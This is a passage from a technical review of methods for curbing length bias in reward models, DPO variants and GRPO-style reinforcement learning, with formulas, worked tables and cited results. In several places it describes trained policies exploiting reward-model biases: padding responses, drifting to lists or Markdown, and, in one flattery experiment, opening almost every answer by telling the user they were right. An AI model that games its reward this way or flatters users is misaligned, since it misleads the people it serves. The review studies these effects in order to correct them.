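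The experimental results are consistent with both positions. Chen and colleagues found that a length penalty produced better policies than the plain reward at similar response lengths. *CoLD* (2025) studied reward models that score the steps of mathematical solutions. It found that a length penalty alone shortened solutions without making them correct more often, and could lower accuracy, perhaps because it removed useful steps along with redundant ones.

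A length penalty is worth trying first because it doesn't require retraining the reward model. The developer should test several penalty strengths and compare quality at each resulting length, because testing only one gives little evidence of what the penalty can do.

### Giving length its own scorer

Shen and colleagues tried to stop the reward model from learning to reward length. They trained two models together, a main one with 7 billion parameters and a small one with 560 million. They gave the small model a higher learning rate and added random noise to its inputs, which obscures the meaning of a text but not its length. They multiplied the two models' outputs to predict which response the rater preferred. If the small model already predicts the choice from length, having the main model learn the same thing adds little to the combined prediction. After training, the developer discards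 the small model and trains the policy on the main model's scores.

In one test, PPO with an ordinary reward model lengthened responses by 34%, while PPO with the corrected one lengthened them by 14%. In a small human evaluation, the policy trained with the corrected model had a 57% win rate over the other. The correlation between reward and length fell only modestly, for example from 0.26 to 0.24 in one model and from 0.39 to 0.24 in another. One weakness of the method is that the small model is not trained specifically to learn length, so it may pick up any pattern that is easy to learn, including a useful one.

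ODIN, the method of Chen and colleagues, makes the division explicit and needs only one model. The reward model has two output layers, called heads, which share the rest of the network. One head gives a quality score and the other a length score, and their sum has to predict the raters' choices. Training also minimises

| correlation(quality score, length) | − correlation(length score, length)

The first term pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length, and the second pushes the length score towards perfect correlation with length. A further term keeps the two heads from relying on the same features. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

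The correlation between the quality score and length was −0.03, and accuracy on test pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Across many training runs, policies trained with ODIN did better than those trained with a length penalty when their responses were of similar length, although Chen and colleagues ran fewer experiments with the penalty. Eight students who compared responses of matched length also preferred ODIN's.

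A reward model can still favour the longer of two answers to the same question when the correlation between its scores and length is near zero. Raters preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. ODIN agreed with them on 82.4% of those pairs, but on only 45.4% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one. These figures imply that ODIN chose the longer response about 73% of the time, against 78% for the ordinary reward model. Some of those longer responses were no doubt better, but a developer should report the two accuracies separately, because the overall correlation hides the difference.

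ODIN adds almost no computation and no new setting to the reinforcement learning stage. It is a better choice than a second model for a developer who is training a reward model anyway. Someone who has only the scores of a finished reward model cannot use it.

### Fitting the shape of the bias

A constant penalty per token is based on the assumption that the hundredth token and the thousandth raise the reward by the same amount. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They first trained an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias. Then they trained a small network to predict the model's scores from length alone, which gives a curve instead of a straight line. Finally, they trained the reward model further to predict the raters' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. During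 this last stage, they alternated between training the reward model and the small network so that the curve followed the bias as it changed.

The curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. If the bias has this shape, a constant penalty per token that is large enough to correct short answers penalises long ones too much.

They compared four reward models by using each to relabel 8,000 preference pairs and then training a policy on the new labels with DPO. The table gives the average length in tokens and the length-controlled win rate against the starting model.

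| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B, length | Qwen2.5-7B, win rate | Gemma2-9B, length | Gemma2-9B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 254 | 58.6% | 267 | 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 227 | 57.7% | 250 | 57.8% |
| ODIN | 244 | 58.9% | 214 | 58.0% |
| Fitted curve | 174 | 62.2% | 189 | 59.5% |

The fitted curve gave the shortest responses and the highest win rates. Length-controlled win rates can favour short answers, but the raw win rates rose too, from 61.7% to 67.3% for Qwen and from 59.8% to 61.6% for Gemma. The gain for Gemma is small enough to be due to chance. The penalty used one fixed coefficient, and a better coefficient might have improved its results. Zhao and colleagues didn't test PPO, in which continued training can lead the policy to exploit any remaining bias.

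Fitting a curve is worth the extra training stage when responses range from a sentence to several pages. If they all stay under about 100 tokens, a constant penalty per token should work nearly as well. A developer who can't retrain the reward model can fit a curve to its scores afterwards, as *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) does. It uses local regression on a set of scored responses to estimate the typical score near each length, then removes that trend as bias.

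### Matching rewards across lengths

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a causal definition in which a reward model is free of length bias if changing only the length of a response would not change its score. Nobody can observe this directly, because cutting a 100-word answer to 50 words usually changes more than its length. They therefore enforce a weaker condition implied by the definition, that rewards have the same distribution at every length. They sort responses into bins by length and add a term to the training loss that grows with the differences between the bins' reward distributions.

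They report their results for length only as plots, which show a better trade-off between win rate and length than a penalty on the ordinary reward. The method's advantage over a simpler correction is that the same term works for other biases. To test flattery, they built a dataset in which the preferred answer usually began with a phrase telling the user that they were right. After ordinary training, the policy used that phrase in all 50 sampled responses to 93% of the test prompts. One version of the correction reduced this share to 20%, and another to 63%.

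This breadth could matter, because *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere. A policy that no longer gains reward by writing more might, for instance, add lists or compliments instead. For length alone, the published evidence doesn't show that the method is worth its extra complexity over ODIN.

Equal distributions are also a questionable target. If long answers in the data are better on average, forcing their rewards to match those of short answers removes a real difference. The version by Wang and colleagues that did best on flattery reduces this problem by comparing preferred responses only with other preferred responses, and rejected ones only with other rejected ones, so preferred responses can still be longer on average.

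### When length carries real information

Like the length-controlled win rate, these corrections can't measure how much of the relation between length and reward is bias, so they may take away credit for useful content that longer answers tend to contain. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may depend on length.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right amount of credit depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic taste hot wants a short one. They keep ODIN's two heads but add a third, which reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

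reward = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score

On WebGPT, this adaptive reward model agreed with raters on 63.2% of pairs, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary one, 59.1% after length balancing and 57.9% for ODIN. ODIN lost far more accuracy here than in its own paper, so the loss depends on the data. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model averaged 261 tokens per response. Length balancing overcorrected, producing a policy that averaged 125 tokens but lost to the ordinary policy in 45% of comparisons and won 25%. ODIN's policy averaged 206 tokens and roughly tied with the ordinary one, while the adaptive model's policy averaged 228 and beat it 37% to 28%.

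However, the adaptive reward model was less accurate than the ordinary one on Stack (59.1% against 60.7%) and with two other base models, although it still beat ODIN and balancing in each case. Bu and colleagues call a question "length-sensitive" whenever the rater preferred the longer answer, so the label doesn't show that the question needed a long answer. The method adds only 0.75% to the time the reward model takes to score a response. It makes sense for a general assistant, which gets both kinds of question, if a test on the developer's own data confirms that it improves accuracy.

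When a program can check the answer, the developer can separate quality from length bias more directly. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) fits the length trend separately for correct and incorrect responses, so subtracting the trend preserves the score gap between them. The uncorrected score favoured short responses, and training with it shortened responses by 35%. A weaker partial correction shortened them by 4% and a stronger one lengthened them by 13%. Full correction lengthened them by 34%, even though it preserved the gap between correct and incorrect responses.

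Overcorrection can also make a reward model rank answers wrongly. *One Bias After Another* found that attempts to remove length bias can leave a reward model preferring concise wrong answers to correct ones. A developer can check for this by taking a few hundred questions with known answers and writing a short and a long version of both a right and a wrong answer to each. The corrected reward model should prefer the right answer in all four right-wrong pairings. The developer can apply the same idea during training by using pairs of answers with the same content but different amounts of padding, so that the reward model has to learn to distinguish content from padding.

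## Length terms in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model, so a developer has to correct for length in the loss or in the preference pairs. Models trained with DPO tend to write longer responses for two reasons. Raters tend to prefer longer answers, and the loss sums the log-probability ratio between the trained model and the reference model over every token, which gives long responses more weight. Most published corrections deal mainly with one of these causes.

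### The DPO loss

For one preference pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β log [π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, w is the preferred response (the winner) and l is the other response (the loser). π(w|x) is the winner's probability under the policy, and π_ref(w|x) is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. σ is the logistic function, and β controls how closely the policy stays to the reference model. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

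Each β log [π / π_ref] term is a response's implicit reward, which is positive if the policy makes the response more likely than the reference model does. The loss falls as the preferred response's implicit reward increases relative to the rejected response's.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, a 100-token response gains 1 and a 200-token response gains 2. Small changes per token therefore reduce the loss quickly when the preferred response, or winner, is long. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, notes that each training step raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, which encourages verbosity if winners are systematically longer. A long winner also has more points at which the text continues, and raising its probability makes the end marker less likely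 at each of them.

DPO can lengthen a model's responses by far more than the length difference in its preference data. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in the dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. After DPO, the model's responses were about twice as long as those in the data.

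Park and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. On the dataset's responses, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On responses the trained policy wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward. A developer who checks for length bias only on the dataset's responses could therefore miss it.

### Deriving a length term

Park and colleagues start from the usual goal of preference training, which is a high reward with a KL penalty, and subtract a price α for each token:

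maximise the average of r(x,y) − α|y|, minus β × KL

r(x,y) is the reward behind the raters' choices and |y| is the response's length in tokens. The policy that achieves this maximum is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( (r(x,y) − α|y|) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + α|y| + β log Z(x)

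In the usual model of preferences, a rater prefers the winner with probability σ( r(x,w) − r(x,l) ). Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels, which leaves

loss = −log σ( β log [π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)] + α(|w| − |l|) )

The plus sign is correct, even though it lowers the loss when the winner is longer. The length difference already explains part of the rater's choice, so the training update should move the policy less towards the winner, and a lower loss has that effect. When the winner is shorter, the loss is higher and the update moves the policy further towards it.

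The table shows the size of that push for the invented answers about limescale: A (padded, 90 words), B (short and complete, 30 words), C (two facts missing, 30 words) and D (abbreviated, 15 words). Each value is the weight on a pair at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are identical. For simplicity, α is applied per word.

| Rater's choice | Length difference | α = 0 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 |
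|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| B over A | −60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| B over C | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B over D | +15 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The length term weakens the training signal from a rater who was misled by padding. It doesn't affect the comparison between B and C, which have the same length, so the policy can still learn from that pair not to omit facts. But a high α also weakens the signal from the preference for B over D, which is evidence that readers dislike abbreviations.

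The strength of the penalty depends on β as well. In the formula for the best policy, each extra token multiplies a response's probability by exp(−α/β). With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, ten extra tokens reduce the probability to 37% of what it would be without the penalty. A developer who lowers β without lowering α also strengthens the length penalty.

### What the length term achieved

Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the trained models' responses against the preferred responses in the datasets. The length term made responses much shorter. Win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, shortening responses this much without a clear drop in win rate is a good result.

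Raising β also shortens responses, because it keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but it restricts whatever else the policy could learn. At similar average lengths, models trained with the length term and a low β had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries than models trained with a high β and no length term.

The length term also changed how training progressed. Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of dialogue responses within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, but the responses kept getting longer. With the length term, the win rate improved steadily over two passes and finished higher, with responses a little over half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO exploits length before it learns harder features of the data. Their evidence comes from one model size and two datasets with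 short responses.

### SimPO and the average log-probability

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove the reference model and score a response by its average log-probability per token:

reward(y) = (β / |y|) × log π(y|x)

loss = −log σ( reward(w) − reward(l) − γ )

γ is a target margin, the amount by which the winner's reward should exceed the loser's. Meng and colleagues chose the average because it is close to the quantity that guides a model when it generates text. After DPO, the winner had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs. Dropping the reference model also cut training time by about 20% and memory use by about 10%.

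Padding a text with predictable tokens can raise its average log-probability. For example, if a text's 40 informative tokens average −1.2, adding 40 filler tokens that average −0.2 raises the average to −0.7.

| | Tokens | Sum | Average | SimPO reward at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative text | 40 | −48 | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| With filler | 80 | −56 | −0.7 | −1.4 |

The sum disfavours the padding, while the average favours it. This calculation scores fixed texts, but training changes the probabilities. If a rater prefers the text without filler, the preferred text starts with the lower reward, so SimPO gives the pair more weight. With γ at 1, the weight is 0.88, compared with 0.50 if the rater prefers the padded text. The labels can therefore overcome the advantage of filler if the dataset contains enough pairs in which the rater prefers the unpadded text.

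The calculation is a poor predictor of the response lengths that Meng and colleagues report after training. They trained two base models that they had first fine-tuned on example conversations, and two finished assistants ("Instruct"). The table gives the change in average response length on AlpacaEval 2 from the starting model, followed by the length-controlled win rate. "Length term" is Park and colleagues' method.

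| Starting model | Length: DPO | Length: length term | Length: SimPO | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: length term | Win rate: SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | +62% | +46% | +104% | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Mistral Instruct | +8% | +6% | +31% | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 3 Base | +46% | +41% | +66% | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | −2% | −3% | −5% | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% |

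SimPO's responses were longer than DPO's in three of the four cases, by up to 26%. They also won more often, even after correcting for length, so SimPO seems to improve quality without reliably making models concise. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO exploits length very little, because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. But in their own results for Mistral Instruct, the raw rate was higher (34.8% against 32.1%).

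Removing length normalisation from SimPO directly tests the sum of log probabilities against the average. The sum penalises padding in the calculation, yet training on it produced long, repetitive text. Mistral Base's responses became 26% longer than with the average, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Meng and colleagues explain that a long preferred response starts with a low sum, so training has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to rank it above the rejected one. Training on the sum made Mistral Instruct's responses slightly shorter on AlpacaEval 2 but longer on a second benchmark.

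### Normalising DPO itself

A developer can keep the reference model and divide DPO's implicit reward by the response's length. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report for a small language model, describes this method and justifies it on the grounds that, with a summed reward, the gap between two responses of different lengths partly reflects length instead of quality.

If the policy and the reference model assign the same probability to each filler token, the filler adds zero to the sum in this reward. Doubling a response's length with such tokens therefore halves the average, which lowers a positive reward and raises a negative one.

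The effect of length normalisation on DPO seems to depend on the data. In tests by Meng and colleagues, it raised Mistral Base's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% with training pairs in which the preferred response tended to be longer. It lowered Mistral Instruct's rate from 26.8% to 21.7% with pairs of similar length. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that adding length normalisation to its own variant of DPO significantly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks.

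Dividing by length also makes β much weaker, so a developer has to retune it. *Limite 1B* uses a β of 5, whereas ordinary DPO often uses about 0.1. Divided by length, a β of 5 becomes 0.1 for a 50-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token response.

### When the labels carry the bias

Length normalisation can't correct preference labels that favour an answer because it is longer. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) found that SimPO's responses were shorter than DPO's on average but showed just as much length bias. Both methods trained on pairs labelled by a reward model that its developers had corrected for length. Methods that trained directly on the reward model's scores showed much less bias. This is probably because a pair records only which response won, so a narrow win by a much longer response counts as much as a clear win. A developer who has a well-corrected reward model should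 consider training on its scores instead of converting them into pairs.

Better labels can still help methods that use pairs. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) corrected a reward model, used it to label pairs and trained on them with ordinary DPO. It reports a higher win rate and better length control than DPO with Park and colleagues' length term. When Meng and colleagues relabelled their data for Llama 3 Instruct with a stronger reward model, SimPO and DPO both had a raw win rate of 47.5%, but SimPO's responses were 11% shorter.

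Bias can also build up over repeated rounds of training, in which the model writes new responses, a scorer labels them and DPO trains on the result. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) try to keep the mix of reasons behind the preferences constant. They use GPT-4o to infer which features, such as clarity, conciseness or format, led raters to prefer each winner in the original data. A classifier then assigns features to each new prompt, with an adjustment that keeps the overall frequency of each feature the same as in the original data. For example, if conciseness decided 10% of the original choices, it is assigned to about 10% of new prompts. Another model turns the assigned features into written instructions, which the model being trained receives with the prompt.

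Kim and colleagues compared preference feature preservation, which labels new pairs with the policy's implicit reward, with repeated DPO that used a separate reward model to label them. Preference feature preservation gained 2.1 points more in length-controlled win rate. They report that it also reduced length bias, although they didn't design it for that. It needs several extra models, so it makes little sense if length is the only problem, but it suits repeated training in which other preferences are drifting as well.

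### Learning the size of the bias

A developer can estimate the bias during training instead of choosing α by hand. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds a term θ × (d_w − d_l) inside the logistic function, where d is 1 for a response with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts θ together with the policy. If θ is positive and the winner has d = 1, the term increases the winner's margin, so the policy learns less from that pair, as it does with the length term.

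Ferrara and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset of about 31,000 judgments by 227 people. When one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the longer one won 73% of the time. The table gives average response lengths in tokens. The "gap" is how much better the implicit reward predicts people's choices when the lengths differ a lot than when they don't. A large positive gap means the model relies on length, and a negative one suggests that it has begun to favour short answers. SamPO, a method from 2024, randomly drops tokens in the longer response from the calculation so that both responses contribute the same number.

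| | Qwen 0.5B, length | Qwen 0.5B, gap | Llama 8B, length | Llama 8B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 points | 378 | 9.5 points |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 points | 383 | 6.1 points |
| Length term, α = 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 points | 317 | −3.8 points |
| Learned bias term | 341 | 1.9 points | 344 | 3.4 points |

SamPO gave both responses equal weight but didn't shorten the output, which fits the view that much of the bias here came from the labels. The length term removed most of the extra length but overshot, while the learned term removed about half of the extra length and left a small gap. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the length term, because Ferrara and colleagues report only two values of α, and one below 0.005 might have closed the gap without overshooting. The results also can't show which method gave the best answers, because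 with Llama the judge model's scores followed length.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that how much of a shared preference for length is bias can't be determined from the labels alone, because raters would make the same choices whether long answers really were better or every rater simply liked them. The learned term avoids having to separate the two by starting from the reference model and, by default, keeping that model's tendency towards long or short answers, including any padding.

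### Choosing a variant and its strength

Before training, a developer should compare the average lengths of winning and losing responses and count how often the longer one wins. If there is little difference, ordinary DPO is a reasonable start, and normalising by length may do harm. The developer should still measure the length of new responses early in training, because Park and colleagues saw lengths double with a difference of only 5% to 8% in the data.

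If longer responses usually win and the extra text in a sample of the pairs is mostly padding, the length term is the simplest remedy. If many of the longer responses are better, the learned term is safer because it removes less. SimPO is a good choice for getting better responses with fewer training resources, but it shouldn't be the only control on length.

The right α depends on how much response lengths vary. Park and colleagues used 0.005 and 0.01 for dialogue but values up to 0.5 for summaries, where lengths differ by only a few tokens. One way to set an upper limit is to convert the longer response's win rate into log-odds and divide by the typical length difference. In MultiPref, the longer response's win rate of 73% corresponds to log-odds of about 1, so if it typically had 200 extra tokens, α should be at most 0.005. This calculation gives an upper limit because it counts every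 win by a longer response as bias.

With α at 0.02, Qwen's average response in the MultiPref tests fell to 138 tokens, less than half the starting model's length. The implicit reward matched people's preferences on only 28.7% of pairs with markedly different lengths, about what it would score by always choosing the shorter response. On pairs of similar length, agreement fell from 52% to 47%, so the model had also become worse at recognising quality. The judge scored the trained model's answers below the starting model's. The share of responses with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% with ordinary DPO, an example of the shift from one bias to another that *Reward Bias Substitution* describes.

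A developer can watch for the same signs with any length term. A negative gap is the earliest, since it appeared at an α of 0.005, when responses were still longer than the starting model's.

SimPO's γ can also be too high. In tests by Meng and colleagues, raising γ kept improving the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, but the win rate rose and then fell. The average log-probability of winning responses dropped at the same time, so a developer should track win rate and log-probability rather than rely on ranking accuracy. SimPO also has no reference model to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. At the highest of three learning rates, Llama 3 Instruct's score on a mathematics test fell from 78.5% to 57.4%, while at the lowest it stayed at 77.9%.

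## Length penalties in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems

When a program checks a model's final answers, raters' preference for long text no longer affects the reward. Responses still grow during training, sometimes to tens of thousands of tokens. Some of the added length is useful work on hard problems. The rest comes partly from how the training loss handles wrong answers, which a developer can correct for before adding a length penalty.

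### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

Much of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero. The policy's attempts at one problem form a group, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates each attempt's advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

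advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An update makes an attempt's tokens more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO usually needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the estimate, so it doesn't need the second network.

If two of eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the problem provides no training signal about correctness.

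### Why wrong answers get longer

GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt before it averages over the group:

objective = mean over attempts of [ (1 / length) × sum over tokens of (ratio × advantage) ]

GRPO uses the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the attempt. It limits how much a change in this ratio can affect one update.

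Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by length favours long wrong answers. The table shows each token's weight for attempts of two lengths, using the advantages above.

| Attempt | Tokens | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 1.73 | 0.0035 |
| Right | 5,000 | 1.73 | 0.00035 |
| Wrong | 500 | −0.58 | −0.0012 |
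| Wrong | 5,000 | −0.58 | −0.00012 |

When training divides each attempt's reward or penalty by its length, it discourages each token of a wrong attempt only a tenth as strongly as each token of a wrong attempt one-tenth as long. Wrong answers therefore tend to get longer over many updates. Among right answers, the same division favours short ones, but on hard problems most attempts are wrong.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO, replaces the length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. Liu and colleagues used both methods to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics. Responses grew under both methods while rewards were rising, but under GRPO they kept growing after rewards began to level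 off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On test problems, it produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO, with similar accuracy. Because the experiment made both changes at once, it can't show how much of the effect came from the length term.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues dispute the explanation in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They point out that a longer response has a larger divisor but also adds more terms to the sum. They focus instead on the end marker. Training on a wrong attempt lowers the probability of the marker that ended it, so the policy is more likely to keep writing at that point. Training on a right attempt does the opposite.

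Their analysis of PPO, however, supports Liu and colleagues. They find that the average loss on a response of T tokens is roughly proportional to −R / (T(1 − λ)), where R is the reward minus the expected reward and λ is a PPO setting slightly below 1. A wrong answer ten times as long therefore has about a tenth of the average loss. But T appears in the formula only because the loss is averaged over tokens. If PPO summed the token losses instead, T would cancel out and a longer wrong answer would not have a lower loss.

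Both accounts attribute the growth in length to wrong answers, and separate evidence supports this. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than when it used only right ones. Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every attempt received the same negative reward. Its responses grew longer as the loss fell.

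A developer can start by checking the training code for division by length. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. Some newer work already uses a corrected loss. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight. The correction may do little for accuracy, since *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated some of its experiments with the corrected loss and found the same performance trends.

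Fatemi and colleagues prefer to change the training problems. They gave two DeepSeek reasoning models a second phase of PPO on eight mathematics problems that the models could sometimes solve, with no length term in the reward. Across four benchmarks, average length fell by 54% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and average accuracy rose slightly. The rise came entirely from multiple-choice science questions, where the smaller model went from 40.6% to 53.1%. Both models lost about 1 to 3 points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks. The gain in science may partly reflect better formatting, because the reward penalised responses that didn't put the final answer in a box.

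### Penalties relative to other attempts

A constant penalty per word works for chat but works poorly for reasoning, because one problem may need 200 tokens and another 20,000. Many methods therefore compare an attempt's length with the lengths of other attempts at the same problem.

For its reasoning model Kimi k1.5, the Chinese company Moonshot AI placed each attempt on a scale between the shortest and the longest in its group:

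length reward = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct attempt receives this amount whether it is positive or negative. An incorrect one receives it only if it is negative, so it can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) uses this kind of penalty as one of its baselines. One weakness is that the scale doesn't account for how much the lengths differ. If attempts range from 1,000 to 1,010 tokens, the shortest still gains 0.5 and the longest still loses 0.5.

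Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, apply the penalty only to right answers:

reward = accuracy × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

z = (length − mean length) / standard deviation of length

Accuracy is 1 or 0, and the mean and standard deviation are computed from the correct answers to the same problem. The sigmoid is the logistic function, which keeps the penalty between 0 and α however long the answer is. Since α is below 1, a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

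In an example with α set to 0.4, four correct answers are 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens long. Their mean length is 700 tokens, and the standard deviation is about 224.

| Tokens | z | sigmoid(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −1.34 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 600 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 800 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

If the 400-token answer skipped a justification that the solution needed, it would still score 0.92, because the score depends only on the answer's length and final result.

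Arora and Zanette trained two DeepSeek models this way for 100 steps. With α at 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model used about 2,800 tokens per problem on the MATH benchmark instead of 4,000, and its accuracy fell by 1%. With α at 0.2, its average on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2%. Because each answer is compared only with others to the same problem, the reduction varied with difficulty. Training with α at 0.2 reduced token use by 77% on grade-school problems and 22% on AIME, compared with the same training at α = 0.

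They also tried DPO on pairs made from the longest and shortest right answers, and ordinary fine-tuning on the shortest right answers. Both seemed to do worse than stopping the original model at a token limit. Reinforcement learning may do better because the policy keeps producing new attempts and loses reward when they become too short to reach the right answer.

### When rescaling overrides the penalty

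GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel the effect of the developer's choice of α, the weight on the length penalty. If all the attempts at a problem are correct, their rewards differ only because of the length penalty. Halving α then halves both those differences and their standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

The table shows this for the four answers above. The middle columns use Arora and Zanette's own calculation, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts and doesn't rescale the result.

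| Tokens | No rescaling, α = 0.05 | No rescaling, α = 0.4 | GRPO, any α above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.156 | 1.32 |
| 600 | 0.007 | 0.059 | 0.50 |
| 800 | −0.007 | −0.059 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | −0.020 | −0.156 | −1.32 |

Standard GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. On easy problems, all the attempts are often right, so their rewards differ only by the length penalty, and the division turns a mild penalty into a severe one. When Arora and Zanette turned this division on, length fell rapidly and accuracy fell too. A developer who adds a length penalty to a standard GRPO implementation should turn the division off. Dr. GRPO already omits it.

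### Adjusting the pressure to difficulty

Comparing attempts at one problem protects long answers to hard problems, but it applies as much pressure there as on easy ones. Several methods reduce the pressure on hard problems. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) estimates difficulty from the number of right attempts in the group, n, and gives each right answer a length reward of

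−α × (1 − e^(−αn)) × z

where z has the same meaning as in Arora and Zanette's formula. With α at 0.2, the factor in brackets is 0.33 when two attempts are right and 0.80 when eight are. The pressure towards short answers is thus more than twice as strong on a problem the model always solves.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses length itself as the sign of difficulty, with a factor of

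1 + α / length^γ

With α = 10 and γ = 0.5, for example, cutting a 200-token answer to 100 tokens raises the factor from 1.71 to 2.00, whereas cutting 100 tokens from a 10,100-token answer raises it by about 0.0005. The formula is based on the assumption that long answers belong to hard problems, so it hardly discourages 10,000-token answers to easy ones. Rescaling within the group would also remove most of the intended difference between easy and hard problems when all the attempts are correct.

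*Think Right* (2025) found in an early experiment that simply favouring shorter attempts cut accuracy as well as length. Its final reward sorts attempts by difficulty and sets a minimum for the length bonus given to right answers, so a right answer somewhat longer than the median keeps part of its bonus.

### Wrong and unfinished answers

A developer also has to decide whether to penalise wrong answers for their length. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports that an earlier method made training more stable by penalising only right answers, and describes why this helps as an open question. One likely reason is that penalising wrong answers teaches the policy to give up quickly on problems it can't solve, because when every attempt at a problem fails, the shortest one earns the highest reward. When the penalty applies only to right answers, failed attempts all earn zero regardless of length.

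Cosine-shaped rewards go further and penalise short wrong answers most. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), right and wrong answers each have one reward at length zero and another at the length limit, with a smooth curve between them:

reward = end + (start − end) × (1 + cos(π × length / limit)) / 2

Suppose a right answer's reward falls from 1 to 0.5 along this curve and a wrong answer's rises from −1 to 0.

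| Share of the limit used | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Wrong answer | −1.00 | −0.85 | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.00 |

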